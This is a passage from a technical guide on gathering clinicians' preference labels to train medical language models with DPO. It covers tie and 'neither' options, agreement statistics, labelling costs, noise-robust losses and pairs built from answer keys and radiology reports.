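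The same paper reports that "surface" features explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than accuracy and harmlessness did. But it counts completeness as a surface feature, even though an omission can make an answer dangerous. For example, an answer about ibuprofen that leaves out the bleeding risk is dangerous for a patient on warfarin.

Separate marks also show which labels to check. If clinicians prefer the less safe answer in 4% of 3,000 pairs, a second clinician can review those 120 pairs before training.

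The number of criteria depends on the model's purpose. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), clinicians compared pairs of answers to psychotherapy questions on seven criteria, including safety, empathy, patient autonomy and overall preference. For the warfarin question, safety, accuracy and usefulness are probably enough. The instructions should also list what to ignore. *ProMedical* (2026) tells an AI judge to disregard length, fluency and writing style unless the criteria mention them, and clinicians could receive the same instruction. Annotators in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) were told to ignore headings, bullet points and bold text. Removing the formatting from both answers is safer, since people may not notice its influence.

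### Why "neither" matters

If clinicians can only vote for one answer or the other, they must choose one even when both are dangerous. This may happen often. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that in a public arena for general chatbots, 17.0% of votes were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. If clinicians voted the same way on 5,000 pairs, forcing a choice would record nearly 1,800 preferences that they didn't hold. Wu and colleagues don't report how often MedArena's users chose either of these options.

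Suppose a model can give three answers to the warfarin question. Answer A says that ibuprofen is fine. Answer B says that ibuprofen is fine at double the usual dose. Answer C is the warning. A clinician who sees only A and B, and has to choose, picks A as less dangerous. DPO then increases the odds of A against B but, as in the earlier example of an answer that nobody compared, leaves C free to change:

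| | A: ibuprofen is fine | B: a double dose is fine | C: warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Possible policy after training | 38% | 2% | 60% |
| Another possible policy | 19% | 1% | 80% |

Both trained policies make A 19 times as likely as B. Under the first policy, a patient is nearly twice as likely as before training to read that ibuprofen is fine. The label records that answer as preferred, although the clinician never endorsed it.

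A "neither" reply keeps a pair of bad answers out of the training data and identifies a question on which the model needs improvement. A clinician can then write an acceptable answer, which forms a preference pair with each of the bad ones. Alternatively, the model can be trained with KTO, a method related to DPO that uses single answers marked good or bad.

Clinicians also need a way to say that they can't judge. *MedSonor* (2026), which had six physicians compare medical models, excluded votes marked "unjudgeable". Without an "unjudgeable" option, a clinician who doesn't know the answer may choose "tie", and the vote will be wrongly counted as a judgement that the answers are equally good.

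### How ties can enter the DPO loss

The Bradley-Terry model has no ties, so developers usually discard them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replaced it with two older models that give ties a probability. One, by Rao and Kupper, assumes that people can't detect a difference smaller than some threshold α. With d for the margin in favour of answer A, it gives

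P(A preferred) = σ(d − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(d − α) · σ(−d − α)

Chen and colleagues set α to log 3, or about 1.1, so that two equally good answers tie half the time. At a margin of 0, the probabilities are 25% for A, 50% for a tie and 25% for B. At a margin of 2, they are 71%, 25% and 4%. The loss is the negative log of the probability assigned to the clinician's choice. For a tie, the loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 1.40 at a margin of 2, so training on ties moves the margin towards zero. The other model, by Davidson, uses a different formula with the same effect.

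The researchers tested these losses on translation and summarisation, treating pairs of answers with nearly equal automatic scores as ties. Ordinary DPO did worse when the researchers added these pairs to its training data with the slightly higher-scoring answer marked as preferred. The two new losses avoided most of this decline. Models trained with them did about as well as ordinary DPO trained without ties, and stayed closer to the reference model.

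A small medical team can therefore discard its ties without much loss, and train on them if its model drifts too far from the reference model. It should never record "neither" as a tie, because training towards a margin of zero keeps the odds between the two answers as they were in the reference model and doesn't make two dangerous answers less common.

### Blinding and answer order

Clinicians shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, because they may favour a familiar name or their hospital's own system. MedArena hides the models' names, and it shows the voting buttons only after both answers are complete. Clinicians may still recognise a model by its style.

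The order of the answers should be random for every pair. If the newer model's answers always appear on the left, a habit of choosing the left-hand answer looks like a preference for the newer model. *MedSonor* also randomised the order of the questions, so that tiredness late in a session didn't always affect the same questions.

Order effects are easy to check for. If the answers are placed in random order, about half of all decisive votes should go to A. In 1,000 votes, a share outside 47–53% would be a warning sign. Randomisation prevents a habit of choosing A from favouring one model, but each careless vote is still a wrong or meaningless label. Showing some clinicians the same pair twice, with the answers swapped, helps to identify those who choose by position.

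### What the clinician can see

The right answer to a question about ibuprofen may depend on the patient's kidney function, previous bleeds and other medicines. Clinicians can judge answers better with the patient's record, but they should generally see the same information as the model.

A model that will have access to patients' records in use should also have them when it writes the answers for comparison. Suppose only the clinician can see a record that mentions a stomach ulcer, and prefers an answer that happens to say "because of your ulcer". Training on that preference rewards the model for inventing a medical history. If neither the clinician nor the model has the record, the better answer may be one that asks about previous bleeding.

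### Where the patient's values should decide

Some choices depend on what the patient wants. A man with severe arthritis might accept a higher risk of bleeding for a few days to walk at his daughter's wedding. A pharmacist can explain the risk better than he can, but has no special knowledge of how much the wedding matters to him. If only pharmacists compare the answers, the model may learn their attitude to risk.

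An answer can also mention the patient's wishes without acting on them. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models a cancer case and a cardiology case. Each case came with either no stated patient preference or one of 12, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. The models rated their own recommendations from 1 to 5 for aggressiveness.

All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4. The paper reports this as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but it is about 13% to 27%, which agrees with the paper's own index. Depending on the model, the rating moved in the expected direction in 62.5% to 100% of the relevant conditions. When no preference was stated, the models' average ratings ranged from 2.0 to 3.5.

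This was a small pilot with one run per condition. Nobody checked the models' ratings against clinicians' judgements, and Basu did not test whether preference training caused the problem. But the pilot suggests a risk that a clinician comparing two answers will prefer the one that sounds more attentive to the patient, even if both give the same advice.

One solution is for clinicians to remove answers that contain errors or leave out serious risks, and for patients with the condition to compare the rest. But a clinician might reject any answer that allows ibuprofen, which would settle the trade-off before patients saw the answers. The instructions should therefore tell clinicians to check whether an answer describes the risks and precautions correctly, and to leave the choice between medically acceptable options to patients.

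If patients can't take part, the group can include a patient's stated values in the prompt and ask clinicians which answer serves that patient better. Some prompts should appear twice with opposite values. If clinicians prefer the same recommendation both times, either only one option is medically reasonable or the labels reflect the clinicians' own values.

### Patient data in the prompts

A preference pair built from a real conversation contains the patient's question, and the answers may repeat details from it. A model trained on the pair could reveal some of those details. MedArena asks clinicians not to enter identifiable health information, but this limits how well it can test models on complex cases.

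*PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) applied a technical safeguard, differential privacy, at every stage of RLHF. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the model. It does this by capping the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise to the sum of the gradients. For two datasets that differ in one example, the probability of any result can differ by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy. The factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 1,100 when ε is 7.

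No clinicians compared answers for this project. The preferred answers were doctors' replies from an existing dataset, and a language model imitating a non-expert wrote the rejected ones.

The privacy protection reduced accuracy. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, SFT without privacy raised accuracy from 55.4% to 64.2%. The private RLHF models lost all of this gain, scoring 53.6% to 55.2%. With ε at 7, the model was right on 95% of questions whose answer was "yes" but only 5% of those whose answer was "no". Three AI judges still rated its replies above those of the non-private SFT model.

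The privacy results are hard to interpret. Attacks that tried to identify training examples did little better than chance even against the models without protection, so the experiment couldn't show much benefit. The formal guarantee also covers only one example, so a patient with ten conversations in the data has much weaker protection. The paper says that the total ε is the sum over three stages, but its accounting table gives each stage the full amount. Summing the stages gives the model described as having an ε of 7 an ε of 21, and raises the factor e^ε from about 1,100 to over a billion.

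For most groups, it is simpler to keep real patients out of the prompts. Clinicians can invent cases, or rewrite real questions and change the identifying details. If the group needs real records, clinicians should label them inside the hospital's own systems, and any formal privacy guarantee should cover each patient's data as a whole. The group must also check the clinicians' written reasons, which can contain patient details.

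### A labelling form for the warfarin pair

The form below combines these choices. Clinicians mark each answer before choosing one, so that they consider safety first. The marks follow MOOVE's scale, where −2 means dangerous or seriously misleading, 0 mixed and +2 strong. If the chosen answer has a negative mark for safety or accuracy, the pair goes to a second clinician instead of into the training data.

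| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Pharmacist at an anticoagulation clinic; licence checked |
| Question (invented patient) | I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache? |
| Information given to both model and judge | Adult; no medical record available |
| Patient's stated preference | None |
| Answer A | Yes, ibuprofen is fine with warfarin. Take it with food. |
| Answer B | Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises your risk of serious bleeding. Don't take it before asking whoever prescribes your warfarin. |
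| Can you judge this pair? | Yes |
| Safety, −2 to +2 | A: −2; B: +2 |
| Accuracy, −2 to +2 | A: −2; B: +2 |
| Clarity and usefulness, −2 to +2 | A: 0; B: +1 |
| Overall choice (A, B, tie, neither) | B |
| Confidence, 0 to 100 | 95 |
| Reason | A leaves out the bleeding risk. B should say what to do if the prescriber can't be reached. |
| Hidden from the judge | The SFT model wrote both answers; a program set their order at random |
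| Use in training | B preferred, A rejected |

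## How far clinicians agree and what their labels cost

Two clinicians who fill in that form for the same pair may choose different answers, and every extra opinion costs money. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report figures for both in *ClinAlign*. They began with 103,575 questions from public collections of chatbot conversations. Each question came with a pair of answers and a preference label that mostly reflected an ordinary user's judgement. The language model GPT-5.1 identified 7,034 as medical, and three physicians independently compared each of those pairs again.

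All three physicians chose the same answer for 55.2% of answer pairs and split two to one on the rest. Two physicians therefore agreed about 70% of the time on average, because one of the three possible pairs of physicians still agrees in a two-to-one split. This is close to the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors, who judged different material. The physicians matched the original users' labels in 60–64% of cases. Lyu and colleagues attribute the disagreement with users to systematic differences between clinicians and lay people, but physicians agreed with each other only 6 to 10 percentage points more often than with users.

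### What kappa measures

Two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree half the time. Kappa discounts this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each person picks each option. In the table, two physicians compare answers from models X and Y to 100 questions.

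| | Balanced choices | Lopsided choices |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer X | 35 | 65 |
| Only the first physician prefers X | 15 | 15 |
| Only the second physician prefers X | 15 | 15 |
| Both prefer Y | 35 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.06 |

The physicians agree equally often in both columns, but kappa is close to zero when they both usually prefer X. This happened in *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), where three physicians compared simulated patients in 41 scenarios. Kappa was −0.06 despite substantial raw agreement, because most of their preferences favoured one simulator. One of the physicians, a gastroenterologist, also marked 22 scenarios as "comparable", mostly ones outside gastroenterology.

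The same choices can give two different kappas. If the answers appear in random order and the analyst counts votes for "left" and "right" instead of X and Y, chance agreement in the second column returns to about 50% and kappa to 0.40. Researchers should therefore report raw agreement next to kappa and state which categories they counted.

Lyu and colleagues report kappas of 0.42 to 0.51 for pairs of physicians and 0.47 for all three, conventionally called moderate agreement. These values don't quite fit the 70% agreement they also report, because with two options the usual three-rater kappa could then be no higher than 0.40. If about 7% of the labels were ties, chance agreement would fall to 44% and kappa would be 0.47, but they mention no tie option and don't name the formula they used.

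Agreement varies a good deal with the task. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians agreed 84% of the time on whether answers were correct, with a mean kappa of 0.61, but much less on how difficult the questions were. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports 67% agreement between physicians on one set of diagnostic cases and 92% on another. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians marked emergency triage tools from 1 to 6. They gave identical marks 90% of the time for medical jargon but only 25% of the time for the accuracy of the diagnosis, so high overall agreement can hide disagreement about clinical content. Their marks for diagnosis were within a point of each other in 77.5% of cases.

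### From preferences to rubrics

Lyu and colleagues used their labels to write rubrics rather than for DPO. GPT-5.1 drafted each rubric, a list of 7 to 20 checkable criteria for a good answer, from the question, both answers and the physicians' majority preference. For the warfarin question, one criterion might be "Warns that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding". One physician corrected the draft and another checked the result, and they repeated this until both approved. About 75% of the rubrics needed one round, 15% two and 9% three.

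Writing a rubric for every question is expensive, so the team condensed the finished rubrics into 119 reusable principles. They sorted the rubrics by urgency, missing information, the user's expertise and the type of task. A program then grouped similar criteria, GPT-5.1 summarised each group in a sentence, and physicians edited the summaries. One principle is that when a serious question can't be settled without an examination or a test, the model should state that limit, avoid a definite diagnosis or dose, and suggest a low-risk way to find out more.

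For a new question, GPT-5.1 looks up the relevant principles, about 23 on average, and turns them into a rubric. This let the team add 16,872 questions without paying physicians to label them.

The training method was GRPO. The policy wrote eight answers to each question, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored them against the rubric. The physicians' choices therefore influenced the policy only through written criteria and an AI judge. One advantage over a preference label is that a rubric can penalise an omission that both original answers shared.

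The table shows results for a model with 4 billion parameters. HealthBench is a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria from physicians, and Hard is its difficult subset. The last two columns show results on another medical test, LLMEval-Med.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
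| Drafted by GPT-5.1 | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Generated from principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Generated from principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

Machine-drafted rubrics raised the HealthBench Hard score by 16.0 points and physician-revised ones raised it by 17.7, so the revisions added 1.7 points. The revisions added more to the overall HealthBench score (4.1 points) and the reasoning score (6.9), but the safety score was 3.6 points lower with them. The paper gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

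Every rubric in the table depends on physicians' labels, because GPT-5.1 wrote its drafts after seeing which answer most of the physicians preferred. The 1.7 points therefore do not measure the physicians' contribution. To measure the value of their labels, the team would have needed rubrics drafted without any preference, or from the original users' preferences. A DPO model trained on the same 7,034 pairs would also have been a useful comparison. The results do suggest that a project gets more value from physicians' work by reusing it. The principles did at least as well as the individually revised rubrics on HealthBench, and the team could apply them to new questions at little cost.

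### What the labels cost

The 111 physicians worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, or $15,172.80 in total. That comes to 5.4 minutes and $2.16 for each of the 7,034 examples. Lyu and colleagues don't say how the hours divide between comparing answers and reviewing rubrics. If the hours cover both, the physicians averaged 57 seconds on each of about 21,100 comparisons and 18,850 reviews. If the hours cover only the reviews, they spent about two minutes on each.

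Fifty-seven seconds is close to the median time for choosing an answer on MedArena, where most clinicians can't have read both answers in full. Reviewing a rubric should take longer, because the physician also has to consider up to 20 criteria and think about what is missing, so either the physicians skimmed or the total leaves out some of their work.

A group planning a project should plan for a slower pace. The last column below assumes three minutes for each comparison and five for each rubric review, or about 22 minutes per example. The $24 rate comes from the paper. The other rates are round figures that show the effect of higher pay, since clinicians' earnings differ widely between countries.

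| Pay per hour | Cost per example at the reported pace | Cost per example at the slower pace |
|---|---|---|
| $24 | $2.16 | $8.96 |
| $50 | $4.49 | $18.67 |
| $100 | $8.99 | $37.33 |
| $200 | $17.98 | $74.66 |

DPO needs only the comparisons. If each one takes three minutes and clinicians are paid $100 an hour, collecting one label for each of 5,000 pairs would cost $25,000, and collecting three for each would cost $75,000. Whether the extra labels are worth buying depends on why clinicians disagree.

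### Mistakes and differences in practice

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates two kinds of disagreement, noise and signal. Noise comes from inattention, unclear instructions and other errors, and hides the true label. Signal comes from real differences in what people believe or value. A pharmacist who misses that an answer doubles the dose of ibuprofen adds noise. Two pharmacists may also disagree without either making a mistake, such as when they choose between a safe answer that suggests paracetamol for a headache and another that tells the patient to phone the clinic before taking anything.

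The ClinAlign figures are consistent with either random error or real disagreement. If every split came from random error, each physician would have been right about 82% of the time. But physicians would also have been unanimous about 55% of the time if they all agreed on 40% of pairs and were evenly divided on the other 60%. Three labels per pair are too few to distinguish these cases, but ten could be enough. Random errors would produce many splits of about eight to two, whereas real differences of this kind would produce a mixture of unanimous pairs and splits near five to five. A group could run this test on 100 pairs with 1,000 labels. It could also show clinicians some pairs again a few weeks later, since those who contradict themselves are probably not expressing a settled view.

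*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians to find out why they disagreed. Each judgement recorded whether an answer met a particular criterion, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the labels, so few physicians were much stricter overall than the rest, though they could still have differed consistently on particular kinds of case.

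Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked a detail that somebody could have supplied, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. A group can therefore prevent some disagreement by adding the patient's age, kidney function or other medicines to the prompt. The benefit may be modest, because this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the remaining variation came from physicians being inconsistent in their own judgements. That share could be large, since Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

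Some disagreements probably have little to do with medicine. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined disagreements between annotators of two general chatbot datasets. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other, while factual or other errors contributed to 14% and 24%. ClinAlign's pairs came from similar conversations, so the physicians may also have disagreed about length and formatting.

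### When a majority vote helps

If three clinicians are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, which cuts the error rate roughly in half, from 20% to 10.4%. All three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³), and exactly two are right in another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

But clinicians' mistakes may not be independent. Suppose one pair in ten contains a persuasive false statement that misleads them all, and each clinician is still right 80% of the time overall. The majority is then right only 87% of the time, and adding votes cannot raise that above 90%.

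A group can save money by asking for a third label only when the first two clinicians disagree. With two options, this gives the same majority as asking all three. In ClinAlign, it would have reduced the number of comparisons from about 21,100 to 16,200. If clinicians can also choose "tie", as in the three-clinician comparison in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), all three votes can differ, and the group needs a rule for that.

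Settling clinicians' disagreements by majority vote is harmful when the minority has a good reason for its choice. The vote removes the minority's view from the training data, so the model learns the majority's practice as if every clinician followed it.

### How a 60/40 split becomes near certainty

DPO and RLHF exaggerate a majority even without voting, as in the earlier example where seven of ten clinicians chose the warning. Suppose 60% of clinicians prefer the paracetamol answer and 40% prefer the advice to phone first. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the paracetamol answer by (0.6/0.4)^(1/beta), which is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, when beta is 0.1. If the reference model gave both answers equally often, the trained policy would suggest paracetamol 98% of the time.

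Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the general rule that, for two answers, the best policy makes each one's probability proportional to its reference probability multiplied by p^(1/β), where p is the share of people who prefer it. They give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β. At 0.01 the exponent is 100, so even a narrow majority among people becomes practically unanimous in the policy's answers.

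A reference model that very strongly favours one answer can still override people's preferences, as in the earlier example. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) reports this effect in experiments with two language models.

For real differences of opinion, Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which replaces the KL penalty with two separate terms. One keeps the policy's answers plausible under the reference model and the other controls their variety. With the weight on the second term set to 1, and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the policy would suggest paracetamol 60% of the time. In their experiments, quality fell at that setting, and a middle setting worked best.

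Matching clinicians' proportions would still be an odd goal for a medical model, because the advice a patient received would depend on chance. It would be better to train on a third answer that explains both options and which patients should phone before taking anything. If clinicians on both sides prefer that answer to the original two, their disagreement is no longer a problem for training.

### Comparing the remedies

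The usual remedies work differently for mistakes and for real disagreements. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) provides a way to compare the remedies when mistakes are random. If a share ε of labels is wrong, its method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with perfect labels, or 2.8 times as many when 20% are wrong and 1.6 times when 10.4% are. This is a rough guide because the result assumes a simplified policy and a known error rate.

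The table applies it to a budget of 9,000 labels from clinicians who are each right 80% of the time. The last column covers the other case, a real 60/40 split across many similar pairs. Its values are for a beta of 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often.

| Method | Pairs for training | Wrong labels | Equivalent number of perfect pairs | Odds of the majority answer after a real 60/40 split |
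|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 9,000 | 20% | 3,240 | 58 to 1 |
| Two labels, and a third if they differ | 3,880 | 10.4% | 2,430 | 450 to 1 |
| Three labels, majority vote | 3,000 | 10.4% | 1,880 | 450 to 1 |
| Three labels, keeping only unanimous pairs | 1,560 | 1.5% | 1,470 | 190,000 to 1 |

On these assumptions, single labels on more pairs are the best use of the money in both cases. Repeated labels are still necessary for a sample of pairs, to estimate the error rate. They are also sensible for the test set and for pairs where a wrong label could teach the model something dangerous.

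Dropping contested pairs gives the cleanest labels but hides real disagreement most completely. It also removes difficult material. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. The method is better suited to building a test with reliable answers. *CLR-voyance* (2026) uses it this way, comparing automatic judges only with verdicts that two clinicians agreed on.

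In adjudication, another clinician judges the contested cases. In the German study, one extra rating settled 2,537 of the 2,770 answers that the first physicians had left unresolved. If the disagreement reflects a real difference in judgement, though, the adjudicator's choice is only one more opinion. Adjudicators should therefore be able to record a tie when both answers are acceptable.

Soft labels keep the dissent by using the share of clinicians who preferred an answer instead of a simple win or loss. If the share is s, the loss is

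−s · log σ(margin) − (1 − s) · log σ(−margin)

Over many similar pairs, this has the same optimum as including every vote separately, so the odds after a 60/40 split are still 58 to 1. The model may learn even less moderation than that. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on all the individual labels, and the models still favoured one answer on contested pairs about as strongly as on pairs where people agreed. When the researchers behind *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reversed 30% of the labels, their variant of DPO won 81.1% of comparisons with another model's answers, and DPO won 79.6%.

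Noise-robust losses assume that a share ε of labels is reversed at random. Writing L for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair and L′ for the loss with the two answers swapped, the best-known versions are

conservative DPO: (1 − ε) · L + ε · L′

robust DPO: [(1 − ε) · L − ε · L′] / (1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO assumes that every label has a small chance of being wrong, which stops the margin from growing indefinitely. Robust DPO subtracts the expected effect of the wrong labels, so its loss equals, on average, the loss on correct labels. Chowdhury and colleagues tested both on film reviews after reversing 40% of the labels. Robust DPO achieved an average reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO trained on clean data. With the reversed labels included, ordinary DPO achieved 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83.

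Those reversals were random by design, which suits the method. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that every method, including both of these, deteriorated on a safety dataset with up to 30% of labels reversed. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the error rate vary from pair to pair, which is more realistic for clinicians, who are likely to make more mistakes on some questions than others.

Robust DPO is risky when the minority is right to disagree. If a developer sets ε to 0.2 and the clinicians are split 60/40, the loss counts part of the minority as labelling errors and fits a 67/33 split instead. The odds of the majority answer then reach about 1,000 to 1, compared with 58 to 1 under ordinary DPO and about 11 to 1 under conservative DPO.

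### Which pairs to label

Generating answers costs little, so a group can produce many and ask clinicians to compare only some. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) presents a method for choosing the pairs before labelling starts. The method prioritises comparisons that reveal most about the parts of the model that affect its final performance. In experiments with film reviews and the Anthropic conversations, it made better use of a fixed number of labels than common alternatives.

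*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for online DPO. Its selection method chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Across models of up to 7 billion parameters, this gave little or no improvement over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The method did prevent some runs with a small model from collapsing.

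These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the methods choose different pairs at different stages. Oh and colleagues used AI judges, whose labels cost little. The extra computing time matters less in a medical project, where a few hours of it may cost less than an hour of a specialist's time. Random selection is still the sensible default until somebody tests the alternatives with clinicians' labels.

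*MentalHospital* (2026) describes a simpler way to save clinicians' time. A model that grades psychiatric consultations produced five candidate assessments of each case, and clinicians reviewed only the cases where its confidence was low. They chose the best assessment, and any candidate with a different score became a rejected answer for DPO, so one decision could produce several preference pairs. But clinicians may also disagree about cases where a model has low confidence, so a group that selects difficult pairs and then drops the contested ones could pay for labels it doesn't use.

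### How many pairs DPO needs

A few dozen pairs are probably too few. When *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to write sonnets, DPO on 65 or 97 pairs raised a score of about 42 by less than 0.3 points, and 325 pairs made from only 65 prompts gave no improvement. By contrast, *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports a clear benefit from about 11,000 pairs of a 7-billion-parameter model's own answers, with the DPO model beating the SFT model by 64 to 36.

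The quality and variety of preference data can matter more than the amount. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that a selected mixture of public DPO data gave better results than larger individual datasets. Lyu and colleagues used GRPO with rubrics and varied the number of questions while keeping compute fixed. Scores rose most between 1,000 and 5,000 questions, then more slowly up to 20,000. None of these experiments used DPO on clinicians' comparisons of answers to patients, so they don't establish a minimum dataset size for a medical project.

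A group can use its own data to estimate whether more labels would help. It could label 1,000 pairs, set aside 400 for testing, and train on 150, 300 and all 600 of the rest. If accuracy on the test pairs is still rising at 600, more labels are likely to help.

A model's accuracy in predicting physicians' choices may show why clinicians disagree. If ClinAlign's physicians differed only through random error, a perfect model would predict an individual physician's choice 82% of the time. If they were evenly divided on 60% of the pairs, no model could exceed about 70%.

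## Preference pairs from records, edits and AI judges

Many medical models are trained with DPO without using clinicians' comparisons of answers. DPO needs only a prompt and two texts ranked by preference, which developers can get from existing material or from another language model. The table lists four common substitutes for clinicians' comparisons.

| Source of the pair | Preferred text | Rejected text | What the label records |
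|---|---|---|---|
| Answer keys and single-physician labels | The correct option, or the category a physician chose | Another option | An examiner's or one physician's decision |
| Radiologists' existing reports | The model's report that best matches the radiologist's | The model's report that matches it least | Similarity to what one radiologist wrote |
| Clinicians' edits | The edited note | The AI draft | What a clinician changed before signing |
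| AI judges and stronger models | The text a judge prefers or a stronger model wrote | The other text | Another model's verdict or output |

Some developers also take the treatment in a patient's chart as the preferred answer, as in the infertility project in the next section.

### Answer keys and one physician's labels

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, tested whether DPO improves small models after SFT. They used Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), with fewer than 5,000 training examples for each task. The results below are for the untrained model, then after SFT, then after DPO. F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1.

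| Task | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising urinary tract infections (F1) | A physician's diagnosis | The other diagnosis | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Open-ended exam questions on diagnosis and treatment (accuracy) | The answer key | A random wrong option | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summarising discharge notes (mark out of 5) | GPT-4's summary | Llama 2's summary | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
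| Choosing who should answer a patient's message (F1) | One physician's choice | The other choice | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
| Deciding whether a message is urgent (F1) | One physician's choice | The other choice | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

The exam result is the most convincing. On 410 test questions, DPO added about 33 correct answers for Llama 3 and 29 for Mistral. At least two physicians graded each answer, and they agreed 97.2% of the time. DPO did not improve performance on urinary tract infections, where the rule was simple (white cells in the urine plus urinary symptoms) and SFT had already brought both models close to a perfect score.

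An answer key is better evidence of correctness than a clinician's preference because it doesn't depend on whether anyone liked the answer, but it covers much less. An exam question about a headache in a patient on warfarin might produce a pair with "paracetamol" preferred to "ibuprofen". Training on that pair favours the safer drug but doesn't teach the model to explain the risk or ask about previous bleeding. Even after DPO, the better of the two models got 60% of the questions wrong.

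A single physician, Savage himself, assigned the triage labels using written criteria. He also labelled the test messages, so a higher F1 means closer agreement with his decisions. Other physicians might have triaged the same messages differently. He graded 2,400 messages, and the team kept 1,800 after excluding those that were ambiguous or needed no reply. A real inbox would contain the ambiguous ones too. DPO improved both triage decisions for Llama 3 but only one for Mistral.

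Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while DPO deepens comprehension because it also uses wrong answers. They didn't test this explanation, and it fits the triage task poorly. If a message can only be urgent or non-urgent, the rejected label follows from the preferred one and adds no information. The improvement on triage must have come from the way DPO trains, or from the extra training.

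The summarisation result is weak evidence. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and then graded the trained models' summaries, so a model could score higher by writing more like GPT-4. The gains over SFT were only 0.13 and 0.10 points, and the paper doesn't report that physicians checked these grades.

DPO took two to four times as much processor time as SFT, but the extra time is small at such sizes. On the summaries, 1,000 training steps of DPO took about 160 minutes on one processor, compared with 50 for SFT.

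### Radiologists' existing reports

Hospitals hold large collections of X-rays with the reports radiologists wrote about them. Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CheXalign*, used such a collection to make preference pairs without asking radiologists for any new judgements:

1. A model that writes chest X-ray reports produces four reports for the same X-ray.
2. An automatic measure compares each one with the radiologist's report.
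3. The report with the highest score becomes the preferred answer and the one with the lowest score becomes the rejected answer.
4. If all four scores are equal, the developers discard the example.

The team tried both GREEN, a language model trained to grade radiology reports against a reference, and BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity. For the main model, CheXagent, they used 80,000 X-rays and discarded only 1.6% with GREEN and almost none with BERTScore. Many of the remaining pairs may have been near-ties, which can harm DPO when developers treat them as ordinary preferences.

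The team tested the trained models with a separate program, CheXbert, which detects 14 findings and related labels in the model's report and the radiologist's and measures how well they match. CheXagent's average score rose from 47.9 to 51.4 after DPO on the GREEN pairs and to 53.7 on the BERTScore pairs, so the general measure did better than the specialised one. With the newer and stronger CheXagent-2, GREEN did better, raising the average from 55.1 to 56.4, while BERTScore brought no improvement. Performance on six other X-ray tasks, such as answering questions about an image, stayed about the same on average.

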